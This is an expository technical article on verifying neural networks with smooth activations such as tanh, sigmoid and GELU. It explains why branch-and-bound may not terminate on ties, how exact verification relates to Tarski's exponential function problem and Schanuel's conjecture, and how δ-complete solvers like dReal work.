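# Tolerance and termination in branch-and-bound verification of neural networks with smooth activations

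## How interval splitting checks a network with smooth activations

Neural network verification tries to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set, including the infinitely many that testing can't cover. A widely used method, branch-and-bound, computes a guaranteed bound on the network's output over the whole set. If the bound is too loose to show whether the network meets the requirement, the method splits the set and tries again on each part. For networks built from ReLU, a function made of two straight pieces, the splitting can end in an exact yes or no, but for networks built from smooth curves such as tanh, sigmoid or GELU, it may go on forever unless the user accepts an answer with a small tolerance.

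### The question

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) states the verification problem in its usual form, which is to determine whether h(x) > 0 for every x in a region of permitted inputs. The function h combines the network with the requirement, so that h(x) is positive exactly where the requirement holds. The region is typically a box, with one interval for each input variable.

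An image classifier gives each class i a score f_i(x), and the correct class of a photograph x₀ is c. If each pixel can change by at most r, the possible images form a box around x₀. The function h(x) is the smallest of the differences f_c(x) − f_i(x) over all wrong classes i. If h is positive on the whole box, none of these changes can alter the label, and the classifier is robust at x₀ for radius r.

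Requirements with several parts can be written in the same form. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) turns "A and B" into the smaller of two functions and "A or B" into the larger, so the smallest value of h over the box, called the margin, always decides whether the property holds. The property is true if the margin is positive and false if it is negative, in which case the input that attains the margin is a counterexample. If the margin is exactly zero, the property is a tie. Strictly speaking it is false, but it fails only at the points where h equals zero.

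Computing the margin exactly is NP-hard even for ReLU networks, so verifiers compute a lower bound on it. If the bound is positive, the margin is too. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that a negative bound doesn't determine the margin's sign, because the bound may be loose.

### Two straight lines around a neuron

A neuron adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z, then applies an activation function σ to it. Over a given box, z stays within an interval [l, u], called the neuron's pre-activation interval. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) encloses σ on that interval between two straight lines, one never above the curve and one never below it. This pair of lines is called a linear relaxation of the neuron.

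Linear bounds on σ are useful because they can be combined across layers. A verifier works backwards from the output, layer by layer, replacing each σ with its lower line where the neuron enters with a positive weight and its upper line where the weight is negative. This gives an inequality h(x) ≥ a·x + b in the network's inputs alone. A linear function takes its minimum over a box at a corner, so the guaranteed lower bound for radius r around x₀ is a·x₀ + b − r(|a₁| + … + |a_d|), where d is the number of inputs. The method needs only the two lines for each σ. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) constructs them for GELU, Mish and other modern activations by fixing a slope and then computing how far to shift the line so that it does not cross the curve.

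### Bound, discard, search, split

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe the full loop as it runs in α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, rank first among that year's tools. The program begins with a quick gradient search for a counterexample and then bounds h once over the whole box. If neither settles the matter, it starts to split:

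1. Take some boxes from the pile and compute a lower bound of h on each.
2. Discard every box whose bound is positive, since the property holds there.
3. Search the remaining boxes for a counterexample, and stop with "falsified" on finding one.
4. Cut each remaining box in two and return the halves to the pile.

The verifier returns "verified" if the pile empties and "unknown" if the time budget runs out first. A graphics processor can process tens of thousands of boxes at once.

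*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) gives a small example of how splitting an input interval can make a proof succeed. A network steers a drone using two inputs, the distance x to an intruder, between 4 and 6, and the angle of approach y, between 1 and 5. One hidden neuron computes 2x + 3y, which lies between 11 and 27, and another computes x + y, which lies between 5 and 11. The output is the steering angle, which equals the first neuron minus the second and must not exceed 20. Interval arithmetic, which tracks only these ranges, puts the output between 0 and 22, so the proof fails. But the output can't reach 22, because that would require x = 6 and y = 5 in the first neuron and x = 4 and y = 1 in the second. Splitting the range of y at 3 gives output ranges of 2 to 16 and 6 to 20, both within the limit.

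The true range is 6 to 16. Linear bounds give this range without any splitting, because they propagate x + 2y through the network as a formula. Both sums are positive on this box, so the ReLUs pass them on unchanged. The problem gets harder when a neuron's interval reaches a place where its activation bends.

### Why ReLU splits run out

ReLU returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. If the pre-activation interval [l, u] lies on one side of zero, the function is a straight line over that interval and the relaxation is exact. If the interval crosses zero, the upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u) and the lower line has a slope between 0 and 1, leaving a gap between them. A single split at zero makes the relaxation exact on both sides.

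Bunel and colleagues use a toy network whose output is −ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s), with s = x₁ + x₂ and both inputs between −2 and 2. The task is to prove that the output stays above −5, so h is the output plus 5. Each ReLU lies between 0 and 4, and interval arithmetic can promise only that the output is at least −8, or h ≥ −3. Now cut at s = 0. Where s is positive the first ReLU passes s on and the second gives 0, so the output is −s, which is never below −4. The other half mirrors it. The margin is therefore exactly 1, and no further cut could improve on that. (Chords around the two ReLUs would have given −4 without any cut, but networks are rarely so obliging.)

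A larger network with U neurons whose intervals cross zero has at most 2^U ways to assign a side to each of them. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) generalizes this count to K^U for activations with up to K straight pieces. Once every such neuron has a side, the network is linear on the remaining region, and a linear program finds the exact minimum there. If there is a tie, the program returns zero in exact arithmetic, and the answer is no. The bounding step must respect the cuts already made. Wang and colleagues warn that bound propagation that ignores them can miss that a combination of sides is impossible, and then the guarantee fails.

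A finite search can still be slow. With 300 undecided neurons, the worst case is 2³⁰⁰ regions, about 10⁹⁰. A verifier succeeds only because it can discard most of them in large groups, long before fixing every neuron.

### The same cut on a tanh neuron

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. It curves upwards (is convex) for negative z and downwards (is concave) for positive z. On the positive side, the chord between two points of the curve therefore lies below it, so the chord is the lower line and a tangent is the upper one. On the negative side, the chord is the upper line and a tangent is the lower one. An interval that crosses zero generally needs tangents for both lines.

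How far is the chord from the curve? The University of Bath's *Chapter 2 Interpolation*, a set of lecture notes, proves the standard answer. At a point z between the endpoints l and u, the distance is (z − l)(u − z)/2 times the size of the second derivative σ″ at some point of the interval. The product (z − l)(u − z) is largest in the middle, where it equals w²/4 for an interval of width w = u − l. Hence

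gap ≤ w² × max|σ″| / 8.

For tanh the second derivative is −2 tanh(z)(1 − tanh²(z)), as *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2023) records, and its largest size anywhere is 4/(3√3), or about 0.77, the constant in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024). The gap is therefore at most about 0.096 w². Cutting the interval from 0 to 1 into equal pieces, and taking the worst piece each time, gives these figures:

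| Width of each piece | Largest actual gap | Limit from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0817 | 0.0962 |
| 1/2 | 0.0233 | 0.0241 |
| 1/4 | 0.0060 | 0.0060 |
| 1/8 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |

The first halving of the interval divides the gap by 3.5, the next by 3.9, and after that the factor settles at 4. By Taylor's theorem, the error of a tangent drawn at the midpoint also shrinks by a factor that approaches 4. The gap never reaches zero, because tanh curves on every interval, however short, and a straight line cannot match it exactly. Splitting therefore only reduces the error of a tanh neuron, whereas a single split at zero removes the error of a ReLU neuron.

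### Room to spare, and none

Shrinking the pieces is often enough. Suppose the margin is 0.01 and the lower bound on each piece is below the true minimum by at most the chord gap. Then all pieces narrower than about 0.32 have positive bounds, and two halvings of a unit interval suffice. With a margin of 0.0001, the pieces must be narrower than about 0.032, which takes five halvings. In a deep network, the gaps of many neurons pass through later weights and add up, so the error is larger, but the argument still holds if the bounds converge to h as the boxes shrink and the splitting rule shrinks the boxes in every direction.

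The search also terminates if the property fails by some margin. Since h is continuous, it is negative on a whole neighbourhood of the counterexample. Splitting eventually produces a box inside that neighbourhood, and any sample from that box ends the search.

In a tie, where the minimum of h is exactly zero, the verifier cannot prove h > 0 and may never find a counterexample. Let h be zero at a single point x* and positive everywhere else. The box containing x* has a true minimum of zero, so no valid lower bound on it can be positive and the verifier can never discard it. Only a sample exactly at x* reveals the violation, and testing midpoints and corners will miss x* if repeated halving never produces its coordinates. The loop can then keep splitting boxes around x* forever. Asking for h ≥ 0 instead makes the property true but rarely provable this way, since the lower bound would have to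 reach zero, and curvature usually keeps it slightly below. One exception is h = tanh on the interval from 0 to 1. Its minimum is at the left endpoint, where the chord touches the curve, so the bound is exact without any splitting.

### Sound, complete, and correct up to a tolerance

A verifier is sound if it never answers "verified" when the property is false. The loop above is sound for both smooth and piecewise-linear activations because it discards a box only on the basis of a true lower bound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with the correct yes or no. The developers of another verifier, PyRAT, say in a description reproduced by Kaulen and colleagues that their tool's output bounds are sound in general and that the tool is complete for ReLU networks.

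The term "complete" is often used more loosely than these definitions allow. Li and colleagues call the branch-and-bound stage of α,β-CROWN its "complete verifier", although the tool also accepts tanh, sine and GELU, and the stage returns an inconclusive result when its budget runs out. The name is accurate for a ReLU network if the stage splits at the kinks and has unlimited time, but the loop can't guarantee completeness for a smooth network.

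Allowing a tolerance restores the guarantee that the search ends, but the answer is then correct only up to a small error. The general algorithm of Bunel and colleagues tracks two numbers: the lowest value of h found so far at any actual input, and the lowest lower bound on h over all remaining boxes. The margin lies between them, and the search stops once they differ by at most a small ε. On a tie with ε = 0.001, the search might end with a lowest found value of 0.0004 and a lower bound of −0.0005, which locates the margin to within the tolerance but doesn't determine its sign. Verifiers that always end with an answer correct up to such an error are called ε-complete, or δ-complete in sources that use that letter. Papers on robustness often also write ε for the radius r of the permitted change, which is part of the property being checked rather than the error allowed in the answer.

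### Cutting inputs or cutting activations

A verifier can split an input, as in the drone example, or an activation, as in the toy network. To split an input, it halves the box along one side. That may be the longest side or, in a refinement that Li and colleagues often prefer, the side whose width times the slope |a_i| of the current linear bound is greatest. Each piece is again a box, and the narrower inputs can tighten the intervals of neurons in all layers. This works well with a handful of inputs, but a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784, and halving each just once would make 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

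To split an activation, the verifier picks one neuron and divides its pre-activation interval [l, u] at a point p into [l, p] and [p, u]. Bunel and colleagues found this far more effective than splitting the input on convolutional image networks. However, the resulting pieces are no longer boxes in the input space, and each carries an extra constraint that the bounding step has to use. The only sensible p for ReLU is zero, but Shi and colleagues have to choose p for smooth activations.

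Only the activation cut makes the analysis of a ReLU network exact. *PREMAP* (2024), which checks whether at least a given share of the inputs meets a requirement, proves its algorithm sound when it splits inputs, and both sound and complete when it splits ReLUs in a piecewise-linear network. In the toy network, the kink runs along the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 0. However finely one halves the square, the diagonal still crosses some boxes, while a single cut at s = 0 follows it exactly. A tanh neuron has no kink, so either kind of cut leaves some curvature inside every piece.

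## Sigmoid networks and Tarski's question: whether an exact verdict is possible

Interval splitting can run forever on a tie, but an algorithm that uses algebra instead might always reach the correct answer. A class of questions is decidable if some algorithm answers every question in it correctly after finitely many steps. Verification of ReLU networks is decidable because the search over combinations of sides always ends. Nobody knows whether verification of sigmoid and tanh networks is decidable. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) links this question to a problem in logic that Alfred Tarski posed in 1951.

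"Not known to be decidable" is a weaker statement than "undecidable", which means that someone has proved that no algorithm can exist. A failure of interval splitting does not show that a question is undecidable either, since a different method may answer it. Sigmoid, sine and GELU networks illustrate all three situations.

### Tarski's question

Tarski studied statements about the real numbers that use addition, multiplication, comparisons, the logical words "and", "or" and "not", and the phrases "for every x" and "there is an x". One example is "there is an x with x² = 2". Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026) recount in *On the Elementary Theory of the Real Exponential Field* that Tarski proved an algorithm can decide the truth of every such statement. He then asked whether the same holds if the statements may also contain the exponential function e^x. This question is known as Tarski's exponential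 function problem.

A verification question has the same form, since it asks whether some input in the permitted region violates the requirement. Tarski's original language is enough for a ReLU network, because ReLU needs only a comparison with zero. A sigmoid neuron computes σ(z) = e^z/(e^z + 1), so the language must also include the exponential.

### From a network to a formula

Isac and colleagues illustrate the translation with a small network that has three inputs between 0 and 1. Two ReLU neurons compute f₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and f₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₃). A sigmoid neuron computes f₃ = σ(b₃), where b₃ = f₁ − f₂, and the output is y = 4f₃. The query is whether any input produces an output between 1 and 2.

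Almost every line of that description is already a statement in Tarski's original language. The exception is f₃ = σ(b₃), and multiplying by the denominator turns it into

(e^b₃ + 1) · f₃ = e^b₃.

The query is now a statement about real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential. It is true because the input (0, 1, 0) gives f₁ = 0, f₂ = 1 and y = 4σ(−1), or about 1.08. A tanh neuron with input z and output f can be encoded the same way, as (e^z + e^(−z)) · f = e^z − e^(−z). An algorithm for Tarski's problem would therefore decide every such query, including ties.

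### From a formula to a network

The converse is that an exact verifier that always terminates could be used to decide statements about the exponential. This takes more work to prove because the verifier accepts sums, fixed weights and activation functions, but can't multiply two variables. Isac and colleagues build multiplication and the exponential out of neurons, but this requires a third smooth-looking activation, NLReLU, which computes ln(1 + ReLU(z)).

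They start with the logarithm. For a number x between 0 and 1, a query can demand a number a with σ(a) = x and a number b with tanh(b) = x. These conditions force a = ln x − ln(1 − x) and 2b = ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x). An NLReLU neuron supplies c = ln(1 + x). Everything except ln x then cancels:

a − 2b + c = ln x.

At x = 1/2, for instance, a is 0, 2b is about 1.099 and c is about 0.405, which gives about −0.693, or ln(1/2). For x above 1, NLReLU(x − 1) is already ln x.

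Logarithms turn products into sums, so for positive numbers, ln p + ln q = ln s implies that s = pq. A few separate cases handle the other signs. The exponential is the inverse of the logarithm.

The remaining obstacle is that a verifier can only decide whether an input with a given property exists, while the statements in Tarski's question can alternate "for every" and "there is". Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that every statement with the exponential has an equivalent that uses only "there is", but Isac and colleagues know of no general method for finding it, so they work with a related function, exp(1/(1 + x²)). Angus Macintyre and Wilkie had shown that an algorithm can find the equivalent for this function, and that deciding all statements about it is enough to decide all statements about e^x.

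Verification of networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU neurons is therefore decidable if and only if Tarski's problem has a positive answer. Few networks use NLReLU, and Isac and colleagues leave a proof without it to future work. The queries in this half of the proof are also more general than a robustness check. They allow any real inputs and can relate an output to an input, for example by requiring σ(a) = x. A robustness check restricts inputs to a bounded box and places conditions only on the outputs, so it might be decidable even if Tarski's problem has a negative answer.

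### Schanuel's conjecture

The exponential is hard because an algorithm must be able to tell whether a complicated expression in exponentials equals zero. Computing enough digits will eventually show that a nonzero expression is not zero, but it can never prove that an expression is zero, just as smaller boxes never settle a tie. For that, the algorithm needs an algebraic reason why the expression is zero, and a guarantee that every zero has such a reason.

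Schanuel's conjecture, from the 1960s, would provide the guarantee. *Revisiting the Conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (D'Aquino and Eterović, 2026) states it for n numbers z₁, …, zₙ that are linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that no sum of rational multiples of them is zero unless every coefficient is zero. Under the conjecture, at least n numbers among these and their n exponentials are algebraically independent, meaning that no polynomial equation with rational coefficients relates them. For example, the exponentials of 1 and e are e and e^e, so at least two of the numbers 1, e and e^e would have to be algebraically independent. The number 1 can't be one of them because it is rational, so no such equation would relate e and e^e. Roughly, the only algebraic relations among exponentials would be those that follow from rules such as e^(a+b) = e^a · e^b.

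Macintyre and Wilkie showed that if the version of Schanuel's conjecture for real numbers holds, an algorithm can test whether a polynomial equation in x₁, …, xₙ and their exponentials has a real solution. Such a test is enough to decide all of Tarski's statements. They also proved that a positive answer to Tarski's question is equivalent to a weaker form of the conjecture. By the equivalence of Isac and colleagues, a proof that exact verification is possible for their whole class of networks would therefore also prove this weaker form, a deep statement in number theory.

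Berarducci and Gallinaro reach the same conditional answer with a new proof. Their axioms describe an ordered field with a function that equals its own derivative and takes the value 1 at 0. The axioms also require every non-empty bounded set that a formula can describe to have a least upper bound. Assuming the real version of Schanuel's conjecture, they show that every statement about the real exponential can be proved or disproved from these axioms. An algorithm can then decide any such statement by listing all possible proofs until it finds a proof of the statement or of its negation.

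The axioms are true of the real numbers, so any answer found this way is correct even if Schanuel's conjecture is false. The conjecture is needed only to guarantee that the search always finds a proof. In principle, then, one could write a sound verifier for sigmoid networks today that handles ties, and it would be complete if the conjecture is true. It would be too slow to be useful, because it searches through proofs blindly.

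Schanuel's conjecture still seems to be open. D'Aquino and Eterović assume it without proof in a paper from November 2026, and Litt's survey *Irrationality and Differential Equations*, dated 25 November 2026, describes the basic questions of this part of number theory as very far from being understood. The June 2026 version of Berarducci and Gallinaro's paper likewise leaves Tarski's question open unless one assumes the conjecture. Old conjectures could not safely be called open in 2026 without checking, since Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November on an OpenAI proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, a hypothetical exception to the expected behaviour of prime numbers, do not exist.

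### One hidden layer

In *Verisig*, Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) translated sigmoid networks of any depth into formulas with the exponential, and concluded that verifying these networks is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. For networks with a single hidden layer, they also removed the exponential from the formulas, which makes verification decidable without any conjecture.

In such a network the inputs appear only inside exponentials. Rescaling the inputs can turn rational weights into whole numbers. With whole-number weights, an expression such as e^(2x₁ + 3x₂) equals t₁² · t₂³, where t₁ = e^x₁ and t₂ = e^x₂. Each t is a positive number in some interval, so the query can be written in Tarski's original language, for which an algorithm exists.

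A network with two sigmoid neurons shows what this achieves. Let

h(x) = 36σ(x) − 25σ(2x) − 4, for x between 0 and 1,

and ask whether h is positive everywhere. Writing t for e^x gives σ(x) = t/(1 + t) and σ(2x) = t²/(1 + t²), and after some algebra

h = (t − 2)² (7t − 1) / ((1 + t)(1 + t²)).

Since t lies between 1 and e, everything here is positive except the square, which is zero at t = 2. The margin is therefore exactly zero at x = ln 2, or about 0.693, and the requirement h > 0 is false. Although the question is decidable, interval splitting never terminates on it, because ln 2 is irrational and no test point that a computer can write as an ordinary binary number equals it.

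Besides rational weights and an interval for each input, the theorem of Ivanov and colleagues requires e^b to be rational for each bias b, and the exponentials of the suitably scaled interval ends to be rational too. They call this assumption mild because a tiny change to the network can satisfy it. But e^b is irrational for every rational b except 0, so networks as computers store them will almost never satisfy it without such a change, and in a tie that change may turn a false property into a true one. The small example above also fails the condition, because its upper limit of 1 gives t the upper limit e, which is irrational.

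The condition is not needed when all the weights, biases and interval ends are rational. The troublesome exponentials are then integer powers of c = e^(1/D), where D is a common denominator, and Tarski's method reduces the query to the signs of polynomials in c with integer coefficients. Since c is transcendental, such a polynomial is zero at c only if all its coefficients are zero. Otherwise, computing its value to enough digits reveals its sign. In the example, the only fact needed about e is that it is greater than 2.

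The method fails at the second hidden layer, where neurons apply the exponential to outputs of the first layer. This produces terms such as e^(t/(1 + t)), which no substitution of this kind removes.

The Verisig tool uses the identity σ′ = σ(1 − σ) to turn the network into a system of differential equations instead of running this exact procedure. It passes the equations to Flow*, a program that encloses all the values such a system can reach. In one test, a network drives an underpowered car up a hill and must earn a reward of at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. Ivanov and colleagues split that range into 13 intervals. Without having to decide a tie, they proved the property on 12 of them and found a counterexample in the other, at −0.6, where the reward was 88.

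### Sine and GELU

Sine activations can make verification provably impossible. Gallego-Hernández, Lipparini and Mansutti (2026), in *MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics*, note that the truth of statements with addition, multiplication and sine is undecidable even when they contain only one variable. With several variables, this follows from the fact that sine is zero exactly at the whole multiples of π. A formula can define π as the zero of sine between 3 and 4, and then define the whole numbers as those n for which sin(πn) = 0. It can therefore express any polynomial equation in whole numbers, and no algorithm can determine which of these equations have solutions.

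This result also applies to sine networks with unbounded inputs if the property to be checked can include products of variables. If the property allows only linear conditions, one would first have to build multiplication out of sine neurons, as Isac and colleagues did with logarithms.

However, the undecidability proof fails on the bounded boxes that verifiers normally use. With finite weights and bounded inputs, each neuron's pre-activation stays in a bounded interval, which contains only finitely many zeros of sine, so the formula can no longer describe all the whole numbers. The proof's failure does not show that an algorithm exists, and none of the results above settles the bounded case.

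The translation that works for sigmoid doesn't work for GELU, which multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. That probability involves the error function, an integral of e^(−t²), and no finite combination of arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms equals this integral. So even a positive answer to Tarski's question would not by itself make exact GELU networks decidable. Many programs replace GELU with an approximation based on tanh, which does translate if its constants are rational. Whether an exact verdict is possible in principle can therefore depend on which formula for GELU the network's code uses. Mish, which is z · tanh(ln(1 + e^z)), also translates.

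### Solvers for formulas with exponentials

Gallego-Hernández and colleagues built a solver in 2026 that works directly on such formulas, for both sine and the exponential. It replaces each term such as e^x with a new variable, and an existing exact solver proposes values for the resulting polynomial problem. Their solver then uses interval arithmetic to check whether the values proposed for x and e^x are compatible. If they aren't, it adds a polynomial inequality that the real exponential satisfies and the proposed values violate, and tries again. On 2,512 test formulas, the prototype outperformed three established solvers, MathSAT, cvc5 and dReal.

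Refining the problem in this way can produce exact answers in both directions, but it doesn't always end. Gallego-Hernández and colleagues point out that even checking a proposed solution can be impossible in general, because a computer can usually compute a transcendental function only approximately, while the formula may hold only at the exact value. Their solver also proposes only algebraic numbers, which are roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The only x at which the two-neuron function h above is zero or less is ln 2, which is not algebraic, so the solver can never confirm this solution.

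The solver therefore has two modes. With a fixed tolerance δ, it may return "δ-SAT", which means that the formula has a solution once its conditions are loosened by δ. Without a fixed tolerance, it keeps reducing an internal tolerance until it finds an exact answer, which may never happen.

A tolerance also removes the theoretical difference between ReLU and sigmoid. Isac and colleagues show how to turn any query with linear conditions on the outputs into a question about whether a single output can reach zero. To combine two conditions y₁ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≥ 0, they add neurons that compute −ReLU(−y₁) − ReLU(−y₂), which is zero if both hold and negative otherwise. For a strict condition y > 0, they add an extra input s between 0 and 1, excluding 0, and require y − s ≥ 0. Earlier work had shown that deciding such a question up to an error ε is NP-complete for both ReLU and sigmoid. An algorithm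 therefore exists, though it can still take a very long time in the worst case. The open question about sigmoid networks concerns only exact answers, where y > 0 and y ≥ 0 are different requirements.

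## dReal: answers that are correct up to a small perturbation

An algorithm can check sigmoid, tanh, GELU and sine networks on any bounded region if its answers are allowed to be slightly wrong in one direction. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) proved this for formulas about real numbers in general in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*. The proof led to dReal, a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), the problem of determining whether any values of the variables make a formula true. Gao (2014) describes dReal in *Descriptive Control Theory*.

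### Two answers that overlap

Take a network with one input x between 0 and 2, one tanh neuron, and a connection that carries the input straight to the output:

h(x) = x/2 − tanh(x) + b.

The property to verify is that h(x) > 0 on the whole interval. An SMT solver looks for solutions, so the user asks it for a violation, an x with h(x) ≤ 0. In all the cases below, h(0) = b is positive. Since h is continuous, it can't become negative without passing through zero, so a violation exists exactly when h(x) = 0 has a solution.

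Gao and colleagues write every formula using equations of the form f = 0. They turn an inequality g ≥ 0 into g − v = 0, where v is an extra non-negative variable. The δ-weakening of the formula then replaces each equation f = 0 with |f| ≤ δ, for a positive δ that the user chooses. Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018), in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, weaken inequalities directly, so that both the non-strict f ≥ 0 and the strict f > 0 become f ≥ −δ.

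The solver must return one of two answers:

- **unsat**: the original formula has no solution.
- **δ-sat**: the weakened formula has a solution.

A solver is δ-complete if it always ends with a correct answer of this kind. In the example, "unsat" is an exact proof that the property holds, while "δ-sat" means only that h comes within δ of zero somewhere. The minimum of h is at x = ln(1 + √2), or about 0.881, and equals b − 0.26642 to five decimals. With δ = 0.001, four choices of b give these results:

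| b | Margin | Does the property hold? | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0336 | yes | unsat |
| 0.267 | 0.0006 | yes | unsat or δ-sat |
| 0.26642… (exact tie) | 0 | no | δ-sat |
| 0.25 | −0.0164 | no | δ-sat |

At b = 0.267 the original formula has no solution but the weakened one does, so "unsat" and "δ-sat" are both correct and the solver may return either. At the tie, where the bounding and splitting loop can run forever, a δ-complete solver stops and returns "δ-sat".

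### Why the overlap makes the question decidable

Without the overlap, a solver would have to distinguish a minimum of exactly zero from a tiny positive one, and no fixed number of digits is always enough for that. Gao explains that the solver only has to establish either α > 0 or α < δ, where α is a number that depends on the formula. At least one of these is always true, and a good enough approximation of α shows which one the solver can safely choose.

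The 2012 proof turns this into an algorithm, shown here on the example with δ = 0.001. The slope of h is never steeper than 1/2, so h changes by less than δ/4 between two inputs less than 0.0005 apart. The algorithm places 4,001 points at this spacing across the interval and computes h at each one with an error below δ/8.

If the computed value of h at some grid point is smaller than δ/2 in absolute value, the true value there is below 5δ/8 in absolute value, and the algorithm returns "δ-sat". Otherwise, the true value at every grid point is at least 3δ/8 in absolute value. Any other input has a grid point nearby where h differs by less than δ/4, so h stays at least δ/8 away from zero everywhere and the algorithm returns "unsat". For b = 0.267, the smallest value of h is about 0.00058 and the threshold δ/2 is 0.0005, so rounding errors can determine which answer the algorithm returns.

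The theorem requires δ to be positive, every variable to have a bounded range, and the functions to be computable, meaning that an algorithm can approximate f(x) to any accuracy given a good enough approximation of x. Computable functions are all continuous, and they include sums, products, maximum, sine, the exponential, the solutions of well-behaved differential equations, and compositions of these. ReLU, tanh and sigmoid are therefore covered. So is GELU, because the error function solves a simple differential equation. The theorem thus guarantees that an algorithm with a tolerance exists for GELU networks and for sine networks on bounded boxes, although none of the results on exact verification settled whether an exact algorithm exists for them.

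The grid is impractical, because ten inputs at the same spacing would need about 10³⁶ points. But a single grid point is quick to write down and check, so the problem is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Gao and colleagues show that it is NP-complete for functions such as sums, products, sine and the exponential, which makes it as hard as the satisfiability problem of propositional logic. With differential equations it can become PSPACE-complete, which is probably harder. Both results assume a fixed list of functions and a common bound on the variables, because the time needed to evaluate nested functions can grow exponentially with the depth of nesting.

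### Contract, split, stop

dReal uses interval constraint propagation instead of a grid. This method also works with boxes and enclosures, an enclosure being an interval that is certain to contain every value of a function on a box. But before it splits a box, it tries to shrink it by using the equation itself.

In the example, h(x) = 0 means that tanh(x) = x/2 + b. Suppose b = 0.3 and x is in [0, 2]. Since tanh(x) is at most tanh(2), or 0.964, x/2 is at most 0.664 and x is at most 1.328. Since x/2 + 0.3 is at least 0.3, tanh(x) is also at least 0.3, so x is at least 0.310. This shrinks the interval from [0, 2] to [0.310, 1.328] without losing any solution.

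Repeating the two steps gives [0.491, 1.138], [0.612, 1.027], [0.702, 0.946] and [0.777, 0.876]. The sixth round requires x to be at least 0.845 and at most 0.808, so the box is empty and the answer is "unsat" without any splits.

With b = 0.25 the equation has two solutions, and contraction stalls when the ends of the interval reach them, at about 0.67 and 1.10. The solver then splits the interval in the middle, near 0.89, and contracts each half separately. In the left half, the upper end moves down towards 0.67. After about 20 rounds, the enclosure of h on the remaining interval lies between −0.001 and 0.001, and the solver stops and returns "δ-sat".

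Stopping at this point is the rule in the version by Kong and colleagues. The 2012 version stops when every side of the box is shorter than a width ε, which it computes in advance from how fast the functions can change. Gao and colleagues prove that a suitable ε exists for every δ if and only if the contraction step meets three conditions:

1. It never enlarges a box.
2. It never removes a solution.
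3. It leaves a box non-empty only if the enclosure of f on it contains zero.

The proof also requires enclosures to tighten as boxes shrink, a condition missing from this list. Suppose the enclosure were −100 to 100 on every box and the contraction step did nothing. All three listed conditions would hold, but the search would return "δ-sat" for x² + 1 = 0 on the interval from −1 to 1, which is wrong for any δ below 1. Under Kong and colleagues' rule, the search would avoid this wrong answer but never stop. Gallego-Hernández and colleagues include the missing condition in their definition of the functions their solver accepts, and ordinary interval arithmetic for tanh or sine satisfies it.

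Formulas with "or" also need a logic solver. For example, a classifier with three classes fails if the second class scores at least as high as the correct one, or if the third does. The logic solver picks one of these alternatives at a time and passes its equations to interval constraint propagation. If every alternative is "unsat", so is the whole formula.

### What a δ-sat answer leaves open

The effect of a given δ depends on how the user writes the formula. The conditions h ≤ 0 and 1000h ≤ 0 have the same solutions, but with δ = 0.001 the first allows h to be as large as 0.001 and the second only 0.000001. The formulation matters even more when the user avoids deeply nested functions by giving each neuron its own variable y and equation y = tanh(z), because the weakening then lets every neuron be wrong by up to δ. If a later weight multiplies y by 50, that neuron alone can cause an error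 of up to 0.05 in the output.

dReal never returns a plain "sat". It can therefore prove a property, but it can't disprove one by a "δ-sat" answer to the direct question. Kong and colleagues met this problem in a harder task, where one solver searches for a design and a second solver searches for inputs on which the design fails. If the second solver reports failures that are not real, the first learns nothing from them, and the search can end with an arbitrary box that contains no solution even of the weakened problem.

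The user can make a "δ-sat" answer guarantee a real violation by asking for a larger one. For example, the user can set δ to 0.001 and ask whether a network has an input with h ≤ −0.002. A "δ-sat" answer then guarantees an input with h ≤ −0.001, which is a real violation, while "unsat" guarantees that h is above −0.002 everywhere. If the original question, h ≤ 0, gave "δ-sat" and this one gives "unsat", the minimum of h lies between −0.002 and 0.001, so the property holds or fails by at most 0.002. Charon, the verifier discussed next, uses a similar δ and may return an input at which the property holds by no more than δ.

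Gallego-Hernández and colleagues included dReal in their test on 2,512 formulas, which do not come from neural networks. With δ = 0.001, it returned "unsat" on 643 and "δ-sat" on 558. About 40% of the "δ-sat" answers were false alarms, since the researchers' own solver proved that 226 of those formulas have no solution. They conclude that "δ-sat" formulas are often unsatisfiable, even though the term may suggest "probably satisfiable".

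dReal performed very similarly with a smaller δ of 10⁻⁹, possibly because some formulas fail only at a boundary. For example, x > 0 and x ≤ 0 have no common solution, but their weakened versions have one for every positive δ. The tests don't show how many formulas are of this type, and the 40% may not apply to networks, where the share of near-ties may be quite different.

### dReal on smooth networks

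*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) compared dReal with bound propagation on a graphics processor, using the same trained tanh networks. Each network B is meant to mark out a safe region of a physical system, such as a drone avoiding an obstacle or a cart balancing a pole. The verifier must show that B is negative at every unsafe state. It must also show that, wherever B is zero or more, some permitted control action keeps B from falling too fast, so that the system never leaves the region. This second condition is harder to verify than a bound on the output alone because it involves the network's gradient multiplied by the equations of motion.

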